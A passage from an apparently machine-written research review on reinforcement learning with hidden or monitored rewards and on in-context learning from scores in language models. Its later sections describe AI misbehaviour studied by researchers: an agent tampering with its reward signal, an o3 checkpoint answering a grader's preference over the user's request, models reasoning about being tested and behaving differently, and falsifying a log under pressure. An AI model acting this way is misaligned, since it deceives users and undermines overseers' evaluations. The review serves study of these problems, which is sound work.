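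Of the six methods, only the new one learned the best policy in the vast majority of runs for every problem and monitor. Optimism was ideal when all rewards were visible and moves had deterministic outcomes, but it failed even with the monitor that hides rewards at random. All six methods filled in missing rewards with estimates, so estimation alone is not enough. Early estimates are poor, and in the other five methods they steer the agent away from the places where it could correct them.

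These scores are for the policy the agent would follow if it stopped exploring, so they leave out what it gave up to learn. Krueger and colleagues subtract a penalty from the total for every query. By that standard the new method is wasteful, because it kept exploring and observing rewards after its best policy was already optimal. It also divides its observations evenly among rewards, including those that couldn't change its choices. According to the theory, an agent should query early, only where the answer could change its choices, and then stop.

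### Rewards that never appear

*Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* compares that method with the model-based learner described earlier, which alternates between "observe" and "optimize" episodes and assumes the worst about any reward it has never seen. The model-based learner did better on 43 of 48 benchmarks and about equally well on the other five. Part of its advantage is unrelated to hidden reward, since it also did clearly better in River Swim, a standard test of exploration against a current, when every reward was visible.

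The more relevant test is a grid called Bottleneck, which has a button monitor and some cells whose reward of −10 is never visible to the learner. The model-based learner found the route to the treasure that avoids these cells. The older method kept walking through them because it started with random guesses about their rewards and never saw anything that could correct those guesses. With pessimistic initial guesses, it too would eventually have learned to avoid them. The model-based learner therefore did better because it assumed that unseen rewards were bad, which was correct in this grid.

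When the monitor showed rewards on only 5% of the steps when it was on, the model-based learner still found the same policy, but much more slowly. The learner needed about 30% fewer steps when it had a correct description of this monitor from the start. Meta-training might provide a similar benefit, because an agent that has seen one kind of monitor in many training tasks doesn't have to work out how that monitor behaves.

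### Guessing unseen rewards from similar ones

These learners store a separate estimate for every state and action in a table, so they can't use a reward seen in one place to predict the reward in another. *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*, a 2025 preprint published in a journal in 2026, replaces the tables with neural networks. Its robot looks after eight plants in a ten-by-ten room. The reward is 1 for watering a dry plant, -1 for watering a wet one and -0.2 for spilling water on the floor. One network learns to predict rewards from those the robot has seen, and another uses the predictions to learn the value of actions.

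When the robot could ask to see a reward for a penalty of 0.2, it soon stopped asking and came close to the best possible return. As in the small grids, learners that counted ⊥ as 0 or skipped updates did worse, but their patterns of asking were reversed. The one that counted ⊥ as 0 now asked all the time, and the one that skipped updates asked only when watering plants. The reason is unclear, though swapped labels would explain it. Counting ⊥ as 0 should discourage asking on a step that earns nothing, because the step then counts as −0.2 instead of 0.

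In the next test, the monitor covered only the left half of the room, and the robot couldn't change this. The robot watered plants about equally well in both halves. A tabular learner could not have done this, and a minimax-optimal one would have assumed that watering on the right was as bad as possible.

The researchers then put four cacti in the unmonitored half, where watering one costs 1. The robot watered them about as often as ordinary plants, although they looked different in its input. To measure such errors, the paper defines an overgeneralisation ratio,

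$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\left[(\hat R - r^e)^2 \mid \hat r^e = \bot\right]}{\mathbb{E}\left[(\hat R - r^e)^2 \mid \hat r^e = r^e\right]},$$

which divides the average squared error on unseen rewards by the average squared error on seen ones. It was 1.004 without cacti and more than two billion with them. Most of that figure comes from the denominator. If the predictions stay between −1 and 1, no squared error can exceed 4, so the average error on the seen rewards must have been below two billionths. An almost perfect fit to the visible rewards gave no warning about the cacti.

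In both tests, the robot inferred that things resembling the plants on the left should get water. This was right for the plants on the right but wrong for the cacti, and the robot could not have distinguished the two cases from the rewards it had seen.

A more cautious version trains 500 reward networks from different starting weights. Their predictions should agree where the visible rewards determine the correct prediction and differ elsewhere. To improve its policy, the learner repeatedly draws ten of the networks and optimizes against the average of the five most pessimistic, or against the single most pessimistic one. In this test, the monitored half contained plants and cacti, and the other half also contained five kinds of unfamiliar plant.

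The ordinary learner watered one unfamiliar kind, whose input code was the exact opposite of a cactus's, about four times per episode, as often as real plants. It almost never watered the other four unfamiliar kinds. The cautious versions watered the first kind only about 0.8 times per episode, while watering familiar plants 16 to 30% more often than before. Assuming the worst of several plausible predictions is therefore much less restrictive than assuming the worst possible reward, which would have ruled out watering anything in the unmonitored half.

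The cautious learner had an advantage over the robot that watered the cacti, because it had seen penalties for watering cacti and so had evidence that some plants shouldn't get water. If every visible plant had been worth watering, all 500 networks might have agreed that cacti were too. The paper reports how often the robot watered the new plants but not how much reward it got for this, so it is hard to say how much the caution helped.

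### Strategies that no outer loop had to find

In all these experiments, people wrote the agent's strategy for seeking reward, which was to visit whatever it had tried least, alternate between observing and optimising, or rely less on predictions on which its networks disagree. The results show that such strategies can work, but not that an outer loop would discover them. A brief search of preprints found no study that meta-trains agents in settings where observing the reward incurs a penalty or depends on a monitor, though one may exist. Beck and colleagues describe the closest case, in which the outer loop has the reward but the finished agent never sees it. Because that agent can't request its reward, it can't learn a strategy for seeking it.

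A meta-trained agent could in principle do things that these learners can't, such as treat ⊥ as evidence. Ignoring ⊥ can make the learners' estimates wrong under the monitor that hides half of all nonzero rewards. An action that earns 1 half the time and 0 otherwise would seem to earn only 1/3 on average, because half of its successes are hidden and none of its failures are. An outer loop that uses the true rewards would train the agent to allow for this.

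The Button grid would be small enough for the test suggested earlier, which compares an agent trained on all the true rewards with one trained on only the rewards the monitor showed. Researchers could move the penalty cells and the goal in every task, so that each agent has to look at its rewards to find them. If the theory is right, both agents should learn to use the button, but once the monitor is off, only the agent trained on the shown rewards should cross a cell it knows has a penalty.

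## Language models that see rewards or feedback in their context

A large language model (LLM) can often act sensibly before it has seen any reward, because it has knowledge from pretraining. Its context, the text it reads before answering, can hold a record of earlier attempts and their scores, much as the memory of an RL² agent does. In-context reinforcement learning means that the model improves over repeated attempts because of this record, while its weights stay fixed. Researchers have looked for this ability in models that were not trained for it and, more recently, in models trained over several attempts at each task.

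### Showing a model its scores

In *Reward Is Enough* (Song, Moeini and colleagues, 2025), a model attempts a task and gets a numerical score. On each later attempt, its prompt contains the task and all its earlier answers and their scores, with each score labelled "Reward". In the main version, the prompt also alternates between an instruction to give an answer unlike all the earlier ones and an instruction to build the best answer the model can from those with the highest rewards.

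In the Game of 24, the model must combine four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. With this procedure, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 solved 90% of 100 problems at least once in 50 attempts. It solved 49% when the attempts were independent, with no record of earlier ones. It solved 47% with Self-Refine and 44% with Reflexion, two methods in which the model criticises its own answers in words. GPT-4.1 produced the scores itself by rating from 0 to 3 how likely each step was to lead to 24, so they contained no information from outside the model. They could still help if judging an answer is easier than finding one, as Song and colleagues assume.

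In ScienceWorld, a text simulation of school science experiments, the environment supplied the reward. GPT-4.1 mini did about 20% better with the procedure than with the other methods.

Performance fell when the researchers set every score to 0, and also when they removed the scores and asked only for new answers. Neither change isolates the effect of the scores. When every score is 0, no answer scores higher than the others, so the model can't follow the instruction to build on the highest-scoring ones. When the researchers removed the scores, they also removed that instruction.

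In a better test, the model had to reproduce the abstracts of papers published after its training data ended. Each attempt's score measured how much of the real wording it contained. The scores kept rising over 200 attempts, while those of other methods soon levelled off. The score can also rise because the answers get longer, so repeating the test with random scores would have made the result more convincing.

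Song and colleagues also examined 2,048 attention heads in Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba. Attention heads determine which earlier text the network draws on. In 29% of these heads, attention to an answer was correlated with its score, compared with the 5% expected by chance. The network therefore seems to register the scores, but this doesn't mean that it learns from them.

### Changing the scores but not the attempts

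Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026) ran the missing controls in *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?* They compared records of attempts with true scores, random scores, no scores, and flipped scores, where the best attempt gets the worst score and vice versa.

In the first experiment, Qwen-3.5-9B made 50 attempts at each of 40 problems from two coding benchmarks, HumanEval+ and MBPP+, and ten attempts at each of 40 ScienceWorld tasks. Each program's score was the share of its unit tests (small automatic checks of its output) that it passed. The model did clearly better with any version of the record than with no record. Flipped scores did slightly worse than true ones on coding, and random or missing scores did about as well as true ones.

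The differences have wide margins of error. On HumanEval+, performance was 3.7 percentage points higher with true scores than with missing ones (95% confidence interval −5.6 to 13.0). The experiment therefore doesn't rule out a moderate benefit from true scores.

The records in that experiment could also come to contain different attempts, because each answer depends on the context before it. So Kwon and colleagues ran a second experiment in which every version of the record contained the same five attempts. They tested six models on 30 problems from each coding benchmark, for a total of 360 model-problem pairs. In 213 pairs, a record with true scores did not improve on having no record. In 133, it helped, but random or flipped scores did at least as well. Only 14 pairs were sensitive to the content of the reward, meaning that true scores beat both random and flipped ones.

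The figure of 14 understates how much the scores matter. If the scores had no effect and results never tied, true scores would still give the best result in at least a third of the 147 pairs that improved. They did so in under 10%, probably because many results tied, for instance when the model solved the problem in every version, and ties counted as insensitivity to the scores.

In a third, more informative measurement, Kwon and colleagues gave Qwen-3.5-9B ten attempts in its context and measured how much the presence of one attempt raised the model's probability of writing it again. The table shows the increase in log-probability per token (a word or part of a word).

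| Label on the attempt | Worst of the ten attempts | Best of the ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| No score | 0.416 | 0.162 |
| True score | 0.360 | 0.173 |
| Flipped score | 0.474 | 0.145 |

Showing the attempt produces an increase of 0.416, which makes each token about 1.5 times as likely. Adding scores has an effect in the right direction, making the model less likely to repeat an attempt with a low score and more likely to repeat one with a high score. But scores change the result by at most 0.058, about 14% of the effect of showing the attempt. The difference between a true score and a flipped one is 0.114, twice as large but still much smaller than 0.416.

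A model can copy a failed attempt from its context even when the score marks it as a failure. The model repeated the worst attempt in 2.5% of its answers when it saw the attempts with their true scores, and in 0.7% when it saw no attempts. Moving the best attempt to the end of the context raised the share of answers that repeated it from 3% to over 13%, a far larger effect than any score had. Scrambling the lines of earlier programs barely changed the MBPP+ score, but replacing those programs with attempts at a different problem roughly halved it.

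On ScienceWorld, flipping the scores did more harm when Kwon and colleagues replaced the numbers with words such as "failure" and "partial success". When the model wrote a short thought before its program, it repeated the best attempt in 5.7% of its answers and the worst in 1.3%. It may have been using the scores more or recognising good code better. Flipping the scores in this version would have shown which.

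### Whether the two papers conflict

Both papers find that a record of earlier attempts helps and that the network registers the scores. They disagree about why the record helps, partly because they use the term "reinforcement learning" differently. Moeini and colleagues define it broadly enough to include imitation, so a model that improves by copying from its record could qualify. Kwon and colleagues are stricter and expect a score to control how likely the model is to repeat an attempt.

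The experiments overlapped only on ScienceWorld, where their set-ups differed. Song and colleagues listed individual rewards along with the actions, so GPT-4.1 mini could see which actions had completed part of an experiment. Kwon and colleagues gave one total reward per attempt and allowed at most 32 tokens per answer, which left little room for reasoning. Their prompt told the model to imitate high-scoring attempts and avoid repeating low-scoring ones, so a lack of instructions can't explain their result.

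The flipped and random controls are stronger evidence on whether the value of the score matters. Song and colleagues used neither, so some of their gain may have come from the record and the alternating instructions. But the controlled results cover only small open models and mid-range commercial ones, not the strongest models of 2026.

The scores may also add little information in these tasks, since a model might be able to tell whether a program works by reading it. A bandit would be a clearer test, because the payout is the only evidence about an arm. Song and colleagues note that in earlier bandit studies, LLMs often needed outside help and still did worse than standard algorithms.

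Scores can also be useful without the model reading them. Kwon and colleagues found that a record of the best-scoring attempts gave better results than a record of the worst. Here the program that assembles the context uses the reward to select attempts, and the model only needs to imitate them.

### LaMer: several attempts and a written reflection

No outer loop had rewarded any of these models for using a record well. Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) added one in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* and called the result LaMer. They trained Qwen3-4B on trials in which the model gets up to three attempts at the same puzzle from the same starting position, and a trial ends once it succeeds. The reward is 10 for success and 0 for failure. The outer loop multiplies later rewards by 0.6 per attempt, so a success is worth 10 on the first attempt, 6 on the second and 3.6 on the third.

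After a failed attempt, the model writes a reflection on what went wrong and a plan for the next attempt. The next attempt's context contains the earlier attempts and these reflections. The outer loop also trains the reflections, using the reward that follows them.

The printed prompts never show the 10 or the 0, but the reflection prompt includes the sentence "The task is NOT successfully completed." This sentence is redundant, because the model gets another attempt only if the last one failed. LaMer therefore gives the model all the information in the reward without showing the number. The record also contains details that a score would leave out, such as where a mine was.

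The table compares LaMer with the strongest ordinary reinforcement learning method in the study. Sokoban is a box-pushing puzzle, and Webshop is a simulated online shop.

| Success rate (%) | Sokoban | MineSweeper | Webshop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, first attempt | 41.6 | 52.0 | 73.4 |
| Ordinary training, within three attempts | 44.1 | 55.1 | 75.2 |
| The same, with a record of earlier attempts at test time | 47.9 | 60.4 | 74.0 |
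| LaMer, first attempt | 42.4 | 44.1 | 67.8 |
| LaMer, within three attempts | 55.9 | 74.4 | 89.1 |

On MineSweeper and Webshop, LaMer did worse than ordinary training on the first attempt and much better by the third, as the theory predicts for an agent that gives up some early reward to explore. On MineSweeper, the later gains outweighed the early loss. Ignoring discounting within an attempt, LaMer's success rates score about 6.0 per trial on its own objective, compared with about 5.4 for ordinary training. Giving the ordinary agent a record at test time closed only a small part of the gap, so most of LaMer's advantage came from training with one. Both methods used the same number of attempts per training step, but LaMer took about twice as long to train.

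The Bayesian account explains the gain on Sokoban less well. The model sees the whole board and knows the rules, so a perfect planner in its position would learn nothing from a failed attempt. But an LLM plans imperfectly, so a failed attempt can reveal a mistake it could in principle have foreseen.

Jiang and colleagues also varied the record. With only the reflections, the success rates within three attempts were 56.4%, 80.5% and 92.8%, at least as high as with the full record. With only the raw attempts, the rates were 34.8%, 69.5% and 89.3%. Jiang and colleagues suggest that reflections give more focused guidance. Reflections may also help by reducing copying, because Kwon and colleagues found that untrained models repeated earlier programs much less when they saw a written summary instead of the programs. Jiang and colleagues' comparison does not test the feedback itself, since the model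 could infer in every version that it had failed.

### ORBIT: games the model has never played

Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL*, used a simpler design called ORBIT. They trained Qwen3 models on five games, including Wordle, Hangman and Minesweeper, and tested them on two others, Maze and Mastermind. Each trial had three attempts, and the outer loop counted the successes.

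The formal description includes the reward in the agent's history, but the printed prompts contain only rules and messages from the game. In the maze, for example, the model reads that a new episode has begun and which neighbouring cells are walls. When it reaches the goal, it reads a congratulatory message. The model has no separate reflection step, although it may review its earlier attempts while it reasons.

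| Success on the third attempt, 8-billion-parameter model | Maze | Mastermind |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 0.22 | 0.27 |
| Training on single attempts | 0.45 | 0.21 |
| ORBIT | 0.55 | 0.59 |

The 14-billion-parameter version matched OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Increasing model size improved success most on the third attempt and only slightly on the first, where the largest model could do worse. Lin and colleagues think that larger models may use the first attempt more to explore. After training, when the 8-billion-parameter model failed its first maze attempt, it visited 4.7 new cells on the second, up from 1.6 before training. Training on single attempts had already raised this to 4.1, so the three-attempt objective accounts for only a small part of the increase.

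Moeini and colleagues describe the hypothesis that earlier meta-RL networks only recognised which training task a new task resembled and acted accordingly. ORBIT succeeded on Maze and Mastermind without having trained on either, which is evidence that it learned something more general. However, Mastermind resembles Wordle, since both require the player to deduce a hidden sequence from feedback on each guess.

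ORBIT has no experiment that removes or alters the feedback. A reward input would be redundant in these two test games. In Mastermind, for example, the code has three digits and each black peg marks a correct digit in the right place, so three black pegs already mean success.

### LatentGym: related games and two kinds of feedback

*LatentGym* (Mittal, Castellani and colleagues, 2026) varies the game from one episode to the next but keeps a hidden rule the same. In a typical trial, the model plays ten games of guessing a number between 1 and 1,000. After each guess, it learns whether the number is higher or lower. The hidden rule is that every target number comes from the same set of three.

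Without special training or a hint that the games were related, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash often started every game with the same binary search, halving the range with each guess. They did not use the evidence, although all of it was in their contexts.

The model keeps the full record of earlier games. After each game it receives "standard" feedback, which the main text describes as success or failure and the appendix as success or the fraction correct. A richer condition also reveals the answer. The outer loop receives the sum of the ten rewards. In the guessing game, finding the number on turn $t$ earns a reward of $1 - 0.02t$.

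| System | What enters the context | What only the outer loop receives |
|---|---|---|
| LaMer | Earlier attempts, the model's reflections and a message of failure before each reflection | 10 or 0 per attempt, discounted across attempts |
| ORBIT | The text of all attempts, including the game's own messages | The number of successes in three attempts |
| LatentGym | The text of all earlier games, with success or the fraction correct and sometimes the answer | The total reward for ten games |

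Models trained on sequences of ten games earned 39% more reward on average than models trained on single games. This comparison is less fair than LaMer's because the sequence models played ten times as many games per training step. The change in reward within a sequence is better evidence of adaptation. In number guessing, the sequence model's reward was 75% higher in the last game than in the first, while the single-game model's was 11% lower.

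Even so, the sequence model's total in number guessing was only 5.78. Correct binary search without adaptation would have earned at least 7.7 on average, so the model was still failing games that binary search would have solved. Remembering earlier targets may have made up for poor searching.

Mittal and colleagues also separated gathering evidence from using it, by having one model play the first few games and another finish the sequence given the record of those games. In number guessing, replacing the single-game model with the sequence model raised the reward from the remaining games by 13 to 30% when the replacement played the later games, and by 1 to 17% when it played the early ones. In Hangman, the sequence model's larger advantage was in gathering evidence.

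### Feedback that disappears after training

Of the three systems, only Mittal and colleagues' has a feedback ablation. They trained six models with each of two kinds of feedback on a mixture of four games, then tested all of them with both kinds. The table shows the average total over ten games.

| Feedback during training | Tested with answers revealed | Tested with standard feedback |
|---|---|---|
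| Answers revealed | 8.94 | 8.43 |
| Standard | 9.04 | 8.90 |

Models that had always seen the answers lost 0.51 when the answers disappeared, and then did worse than models that had never seen them. This matches what the theory suggested for a robot chef whose score display breaks. The same reasoning applies, although the missing input here is the answer rather than the reward.

The first column is more surprising because models trained with standard feedback did at least as well as those trained with revealed answers, even when the test revealed the answers, although the difference is within the margin of error. An optimal agent can't do worse by training with more information, so training with revealed answers must have fallen short of the best policy. No version removed the feedback entirely.

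### Where ordinary agent training departs from RL²

Most training of LLM agents resembles RL² less than these systems do. The model often gets one attempt per task, and the grader's score comes too late to help within the trial. During the attempt, the model relies on surrogate signals such as test output, error messages and search results.

The outer loop may still run many attempts at the same task. A common method, which ORBIT also uses, runs a group of $K$ attempts and gives attempt $k$ the training signal

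$$\hat A^{(k)} = R^{(k)} - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K} R^{(j)}.$$

If four attempts score 1, 0, 0 and 1, subtracting the mean score gives the successful ones +0.5 and the others −0.5. An RL² agent could compare such attempts in its memory. In ordinary training, each attempt has its own context, so the model never sees the other three and only the outer loop compares them.

| Formal element | Ordinary agent training | Training over several attempts |
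|---|---|---|
| Trial | One attempt | Several attempts at one task, or at related tasks |
| Outer-loop reward | The grader's score for the attempt | The sum of the scores, sometimes discounted |
| Reward input | None | Often no number, but a message or a further attempt may imply it |
| Surrogate signal | Test output, errors, tool results | The same, plus the record of earlier attempts |
| Query cost | Time or steps spent on running a test | The same, plus reward given up by exploring in an early attempt |
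| ⊥ | A test that crashed or timed out | The same, or an earlier attempt whose result the model never learns |

The last row matters to anyone writing the software around the model. If that software reports a timed-out test run as "0 tests passed", it replaces a missing result with a bad one, and a model that relies on the report may discard a correct program.

### When the visible tests pass and the hidden grader fails the answer

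Suppose a task asks for a function that returns the median of a list. The model writes a draft that sorts the list and returns its middle element. This works for lists of odd length, but for the list 1, 2, 3, 4 the draft returns 3 instead of 2.5. The visible tests all use lists of odd length, so the draft passes them. The hidden tests include lists of even length, so the grader gives the draft a score of 0.

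The model could not have been sure of this result, but it could have estimated the risk. Suppose that 60% of drafts in training were right, and that the visible tests passed every right draft and 30% of the wrong ones. The probability that a draft is right after it passes is then

$$\frac{0.6}{0.6 + 0.4 \times 0.3} = 0.83.$$

Suppose writing extra tests carries a penalty of 0.05 and lets the model fix half of the remaining errors. The tests then raise the expected score by 0.083 before the penalty, so a well-trained model should write them. If the visible tests in training had passed only 5% of wrong drafts, a passing draft would be correct with probability 0.97. Extra tests would then add 0.016, which is less than the penalty, so the model should submit at once. It would probably also submit at once on a project with much weaker tests, because it learned from the training tasks how likely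 a passing draft is to be correct.

With one attempt per task, training on the score of 0 makes the choices that led to it less likely in future, but the model is never told that this answer failed. In a trial like LaMer's, it would get another attempt, knowing that the first had failed even though it passed the visible tests. It should then infer that those tests miss a case and try lists of even length. Knowing about the failure is useful here because it contradicts the surrogate signal from the visible tests.

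A sequence of related tasks, as in LatentGym, could teach the model about the project as well as the program. Suppose half of all projects have thorough tests, which pass 5% of wrong drafts, and half have weak tests, which pass 50%. If a draft passes and the model learns nothing more, the probability it assigns to the tests being weak rises only from 0.5 to 0.56. If it then learns that the grader rejected the draft, that probability rises to 0.91, and the model should write its own tests for the rest of the project.

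If the outer loop trained on the visible tests instead of the hidden ones, the faulty median function would earn full reward, and so would a program that just stored the expected outputs. Another question is which reward a model learns to pursue when it reasons about such graders.

### What follows for the predictions

When reward is visible, the theory predicts that a meta-trained agent's behaviour will depend heavily on the reward's value, as in the two-armed problem. The models that Kwon and colleagues tested showed nothing like this dependence, but their training had not included repeated attempts with visible scores. Their behaviour therefore limits what we can expect from pretraining followed by ordinary training, without refuting the prediction about meta-trained agents.

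The prediction for hidden reward is better supported. LaMer and ORBIT adapted without a numerical reward input, because the outer loop used the reward and the text contained the information they needed. But in these tasks the text usually makes success or failure clear. The coding example is harder because a passing test is only partial evidence of success. None of the three systems trained on that kind of signal.

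The prediction for settings where observing reward carries a penalty remains almost untested. LatentGym includes a bandit game in which the model loses 0.015 for each payout it looks at before committing to an arm. Mittal and colleagues tried commercial models on this game but did not train a model on it. A trained model should look more in the early games of a sequence and commit sooner once it has learned which arm tends to be best.

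The closest evidence on missing rewards comes from an experiment in which Kwon and colleagues set every score in the record to 0. An agent that treated the zeros as failures should have moved away from those attempts, but the share of answers that repeated an earlier program fell only from about 30% to 27%. Filling in missing scores with zeros would do little harm to such a model, which makes little use of scores, but could do much more harm to a model trained over many attempts with visible scores.

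Results from untrained models don't show what such training can produce. ORBIT's training raised success on the third attempt at Mastermind from 0.27 to 0.59, with the same kind of record in context. But this improvement doesn't show which part of the record the model uses, if any. The model could be using the messages of success and failure or the details of earlier games, or it could have learned a better strategy for a single game.

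Applying Kwon and colleagues' four versions to the trained models would help to separate these possibilities. LatentGym's Secretary game would suit this well. The model sees 20 values one at a time and has to accept one, and it earns full reward only for the highest. In some sequences of games, the highest value is always in the same position. A model that accepts an early value never sees the later ones, so it can learn whether it chose correctly only from the feedback. If flipping that feedback made a trained model avoid the right position in later games, the model would be learning from its reward.

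## Whether agents come to pursue a reward they see or one they must infer

An agent can learn from its reward without wanting reward. If the robot chef reads a low score for a spicy dinner and cooks something milder the next day, it may have concluded that the household dislikes spice, or it may just want a higher score. Researchers have argued for years about which kind of agent reinforcement learning tends to produce. Most recent evidence comes from language models that have to work out what a grader will reward.

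Much of the disagreement comes from running three behaviours together.

| Behaviour | In the kitchen | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Using reward as evidence about the task | The robot reads a low score and infers that the household dislikes spice | It ignores the score once it knows that the display is broken |
| Reasoning about a grader | The robot works out what the person scoring its dinners is likely to check | It cooks differently when it comes to believe that this person checks something else |
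| Valuing reward for itself | The robot wants a high reading | It fixes the display at 1, knowing that dinner will be no better |

One agent can do all of these. A robot might also study its scorer only to find out what the owner wants. A robot that wanted something else, such as to stay in the house, would still have a reason to score well.

### Arguments about agents that see their reward and agents that don't

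A suggestion from 2019 is that an agent is less likely to become a "reward-maximiser" if it has no direct access to its reward during training. This is reasonable for a small network, which can't learn to pursue a score if nothing in its input corresponds to one.

However, hiding the reward doesn't ensure that the agent learns the intended goal. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites an agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin but learned to run to the right. The argument is also much weaker for language models. Their pretraining text discusses graders, tests and training, so they can form an idea of their reward without seeing it.

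Alex Turner argued more generally in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that policy-gradient training doesn't require the network to represent reward or aim for it. Reward only sets how strongly each update favours an action. A robot rewarded for clean floors may come to care about clean floors, or may just acquire a habit of mopping. If during training it never pressed the button that fixes its display at 1, no update has directly strengthened pressing it.

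Turner is right about the update. Højmark and colleagues accept his point and don't count a model as reward-seeking merely because it scores well. But the update reinforces whatever led to reward, which can include pursuing reward. Whether training produces an agent that pursues reward depends on the tasks, the inputs and the network.

Critics illustrate this with a two-armed bandit. Suppose only the left arm gives a reward throughout training, and a network with no memory and no inputs learns to pull it. If the reward then moves to the right arm, the network keeps pulling left, because it learned only that action. A recurrent network that receives its past rewards as input can adapt without any change to its weights. After a swap, it pulls the wrong arm a few times, gets no reward and switches to the other arm.

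Whether an agent changes arms depends as much on its training tasks as on its memory. With the payouts of the earlier two-armed problem, each zero from the left arm multiplies the odds of a swap by 4. If the arms were swapped in one training problem out of 1,000, five zeros in a row make a swap more likely than not, since $4^5 = 1{,}024$. If the arms were never swapped in training, no number of zeros makes a swap likely, and the recurrent network has no more reason to change arms than the one without memory.

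The example shows that an outer loop with no goals of its own can produce an agent whose choices track reward, but not that the agent values reward. If the readings had been reversed during training, the agent would seek low readings instead.

Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne (2022) argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* that a capable agent can't tell its reward from what the reward stands for. In their example, a box displays a number that measures how well the world is going, and a camera sends this number to the agent as its reward. The reward might be the number on the box or the number in front of the camera, and both hypotheses fit everything the agent has seen. It could test them by holding a piece of paper with a 1 on it in front of the camera. The test takes little effort and its result will favour the second hypothesis, so the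 agent's best plan from then on is to control what the camera records.

Cohen and colleagues state several assumptions, including that the agent does not start with a strong bias towards the box. Their argument also concerns an agent that plans to maximise its predicted reward, and Turner doubts that training produces such agents by default. The two arguments are compatible, because Cohen and colleagues describe only what such an agent would do if it existed.

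For a meta-trained agent with fixed weights, the trick with the paper is like the button that fixes the robot's display at 1. An outer loop that uses the true reward discourages the trick only if some training tasks allowed it. If none did, following the box earned the same return as following the camera. Hiding the number leaves a similar ambiguity, because an agent that never sees its reward can learn to do either what its owner wants or what its grader will score highly, and both work equally well as long as the grader is accurate.

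### Altering the displayed reward after training

The 2019 suggestion came up in response to a proposed experiment. Researchers would train an agent that observes the reward from its previous step, and after training they would change the reward it observes. The agent might pursue the changed reward or continue with the original task.

Reversing the readings in a bandit can't distinguish an agent that uses reward as evidence from one that pursues high readings. In the two-armed problem, both agents follow the reversed readings to the bad arm and earn 2.79. The first agent has to rely on the readings because they are its only evidence about which arm is good.

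The test needs a task with some sign of success besides the displayed reward. Suppose the agent walks across a grid to a visible goal, and its display shows 1 when it arrives. After training, the experimenters make the display show 0 at the goal and 1 in an empty corner. If the agent still walks to the goal, it isn't pursuing the display. If it settles in the corner, it may be pursuing the reading itself, or it may be relying on the reading more than on appearance to identify the goal, which would be sensible if goals often changed their appearance during training.

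An experiment can rule out misplaced trust only if the agent knows that the display is wrong. The experimenters could include training tasks in which a red lamp marks a broken display, then switch on the lamp in an unfamiliar task. But if the outer loop uses the true reward, those training tasks also penalise the agent for chasing a false reading, which is the behaviour the test is meant to find.

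No published study seems to have run this experiment with a meta-trained agent that could choose between a high reading and a good outcome. The two closest studies altered the rewards in a network's context. Fang and Rajan set the rewards to zero but measured the network's map. Kwon and colleagues flipped the scores of earlier attempts but used models that had not been trained on such records.

Højmark and colleagues show a loosely similar case with a checkpoint of OpenAI's o3, a version of the model saved partway through training. A user asked it for an odd number, but metadata in the prompt described a grader that rewarded even ones. The checkpoint reasoned about the grader and answered with an even number. This is one transcript that the researchers picked out. With this method in general, a capable model may also recognise the metadata as a test and give the answer it thinks the testers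 want.

### Models that write about their graders

In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) studied o3's chain of thought, the reasoning text it produces before an answer. They borrow the word "metagaming" from tabletop games, where it means using knowledge from outside the game to choose a move. For a model, it means reasoning about feedback or oversight outside the scenario it has been given. This reasoning counts as metagaming even if the model is wrong about the feedback or doesn't decide whether it is in training, a test or real use.

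They followed a part of o3's training that aimed only at capabilities and came before any safety training. On alignment tests, the share of answers in which the model wrote that it might be in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%. On capability tests this share stayed at zero, but metagaming in the wider sense rose on both kinds of test. In one test it rose although the reasoning stayed about the same length, so longer reasoning doesn't explain that increase.

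Incentives also affected how often the model reasoned about the evaluation. When the researchers told it that scoring above a threshold would block its deployment, this reasoning became much more common over training. There was no such increase when they told it that scoring below the threshold would block deployment.

The released o3 went through further training, including safety training. The table compares it with the last checkpoint before that.

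| Test | Metagaming, late checkpoint | Metagaming, released o3 | Misaligned actions, late checkpoint | Misaligned actions, released o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions where a high score blocks deployment | 23.5% | 54.5% | 1.7% | 10.8% |
| Pressure to falsify a log | 54.9% | 2.7% | 95.2% | 0.7% |

On a third test, an impossible coding task, metagaming fell only from 62.1% to 58.3%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya can't yet say whether the model in the log test stopped reasoning about oversight or stopped writing that reasoning down, so the large fall there may not be a success for safety training.

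Metagaming also isn't the same as misbehaviour. In one test, it became more common during capabilities training, while the rate of misaligned actions ended up about where it started. It is rare in ordinary use. Schoen and Nitishinskaya confirmed it in about 0.01% of conversations sampled from OpenAI's internal coding traffic and about 0.03% of the model's turns sampled from ChatGPT traffic.

### An explanation without a desire for reward

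These results fit an explanation in which the model doesn't have the goal of getting reward. Psychologists call cues that let participants guess an experiment's purpose and act accordingly "demand characteristics". A language model has read about graders and alignment tests, so it too can guess what a task is for. Correct guesses tend to earn reward, so training makes guessing more common. This can happen without the model wanting reward, just as people can know which brain signals reinforce their behaviour without wanting those signals.

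On this account, a model should guess less when nothing suggests a test. The low rates in ordinary use fit this, although a model that wanted reward would also have little to reason about if it thought nobody was scoring it. The results from the two versions of the deployment test are harder to explain, because the model learned that it was being evaluated in both but reasoned more about the evaluation in only one. So cues of a test are not enough to increase this reasoning, unless a rule that punishes high scores is itself a cue that something odd is going on.

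*Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of OLMo 3* used published checkpoints from every stage of training of Olmo 3, an open model, to measure how often the model wrote that it might be in an evaluation. The rate was about 1% during pretraining. It rose substantially when the model learned to imitate example answers, collapsed when it trained on pairs of better and worse answers, and rose again during reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), where a program checks each answer. About three more weeks of RLVR roughly doubled the rate.

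The late rise supports the idea that reinforcement learning amplifies such guesses. But the first large rise came from imitation, before any grader had scored the model, so a model can learn to write about tests without being rewarded for it.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

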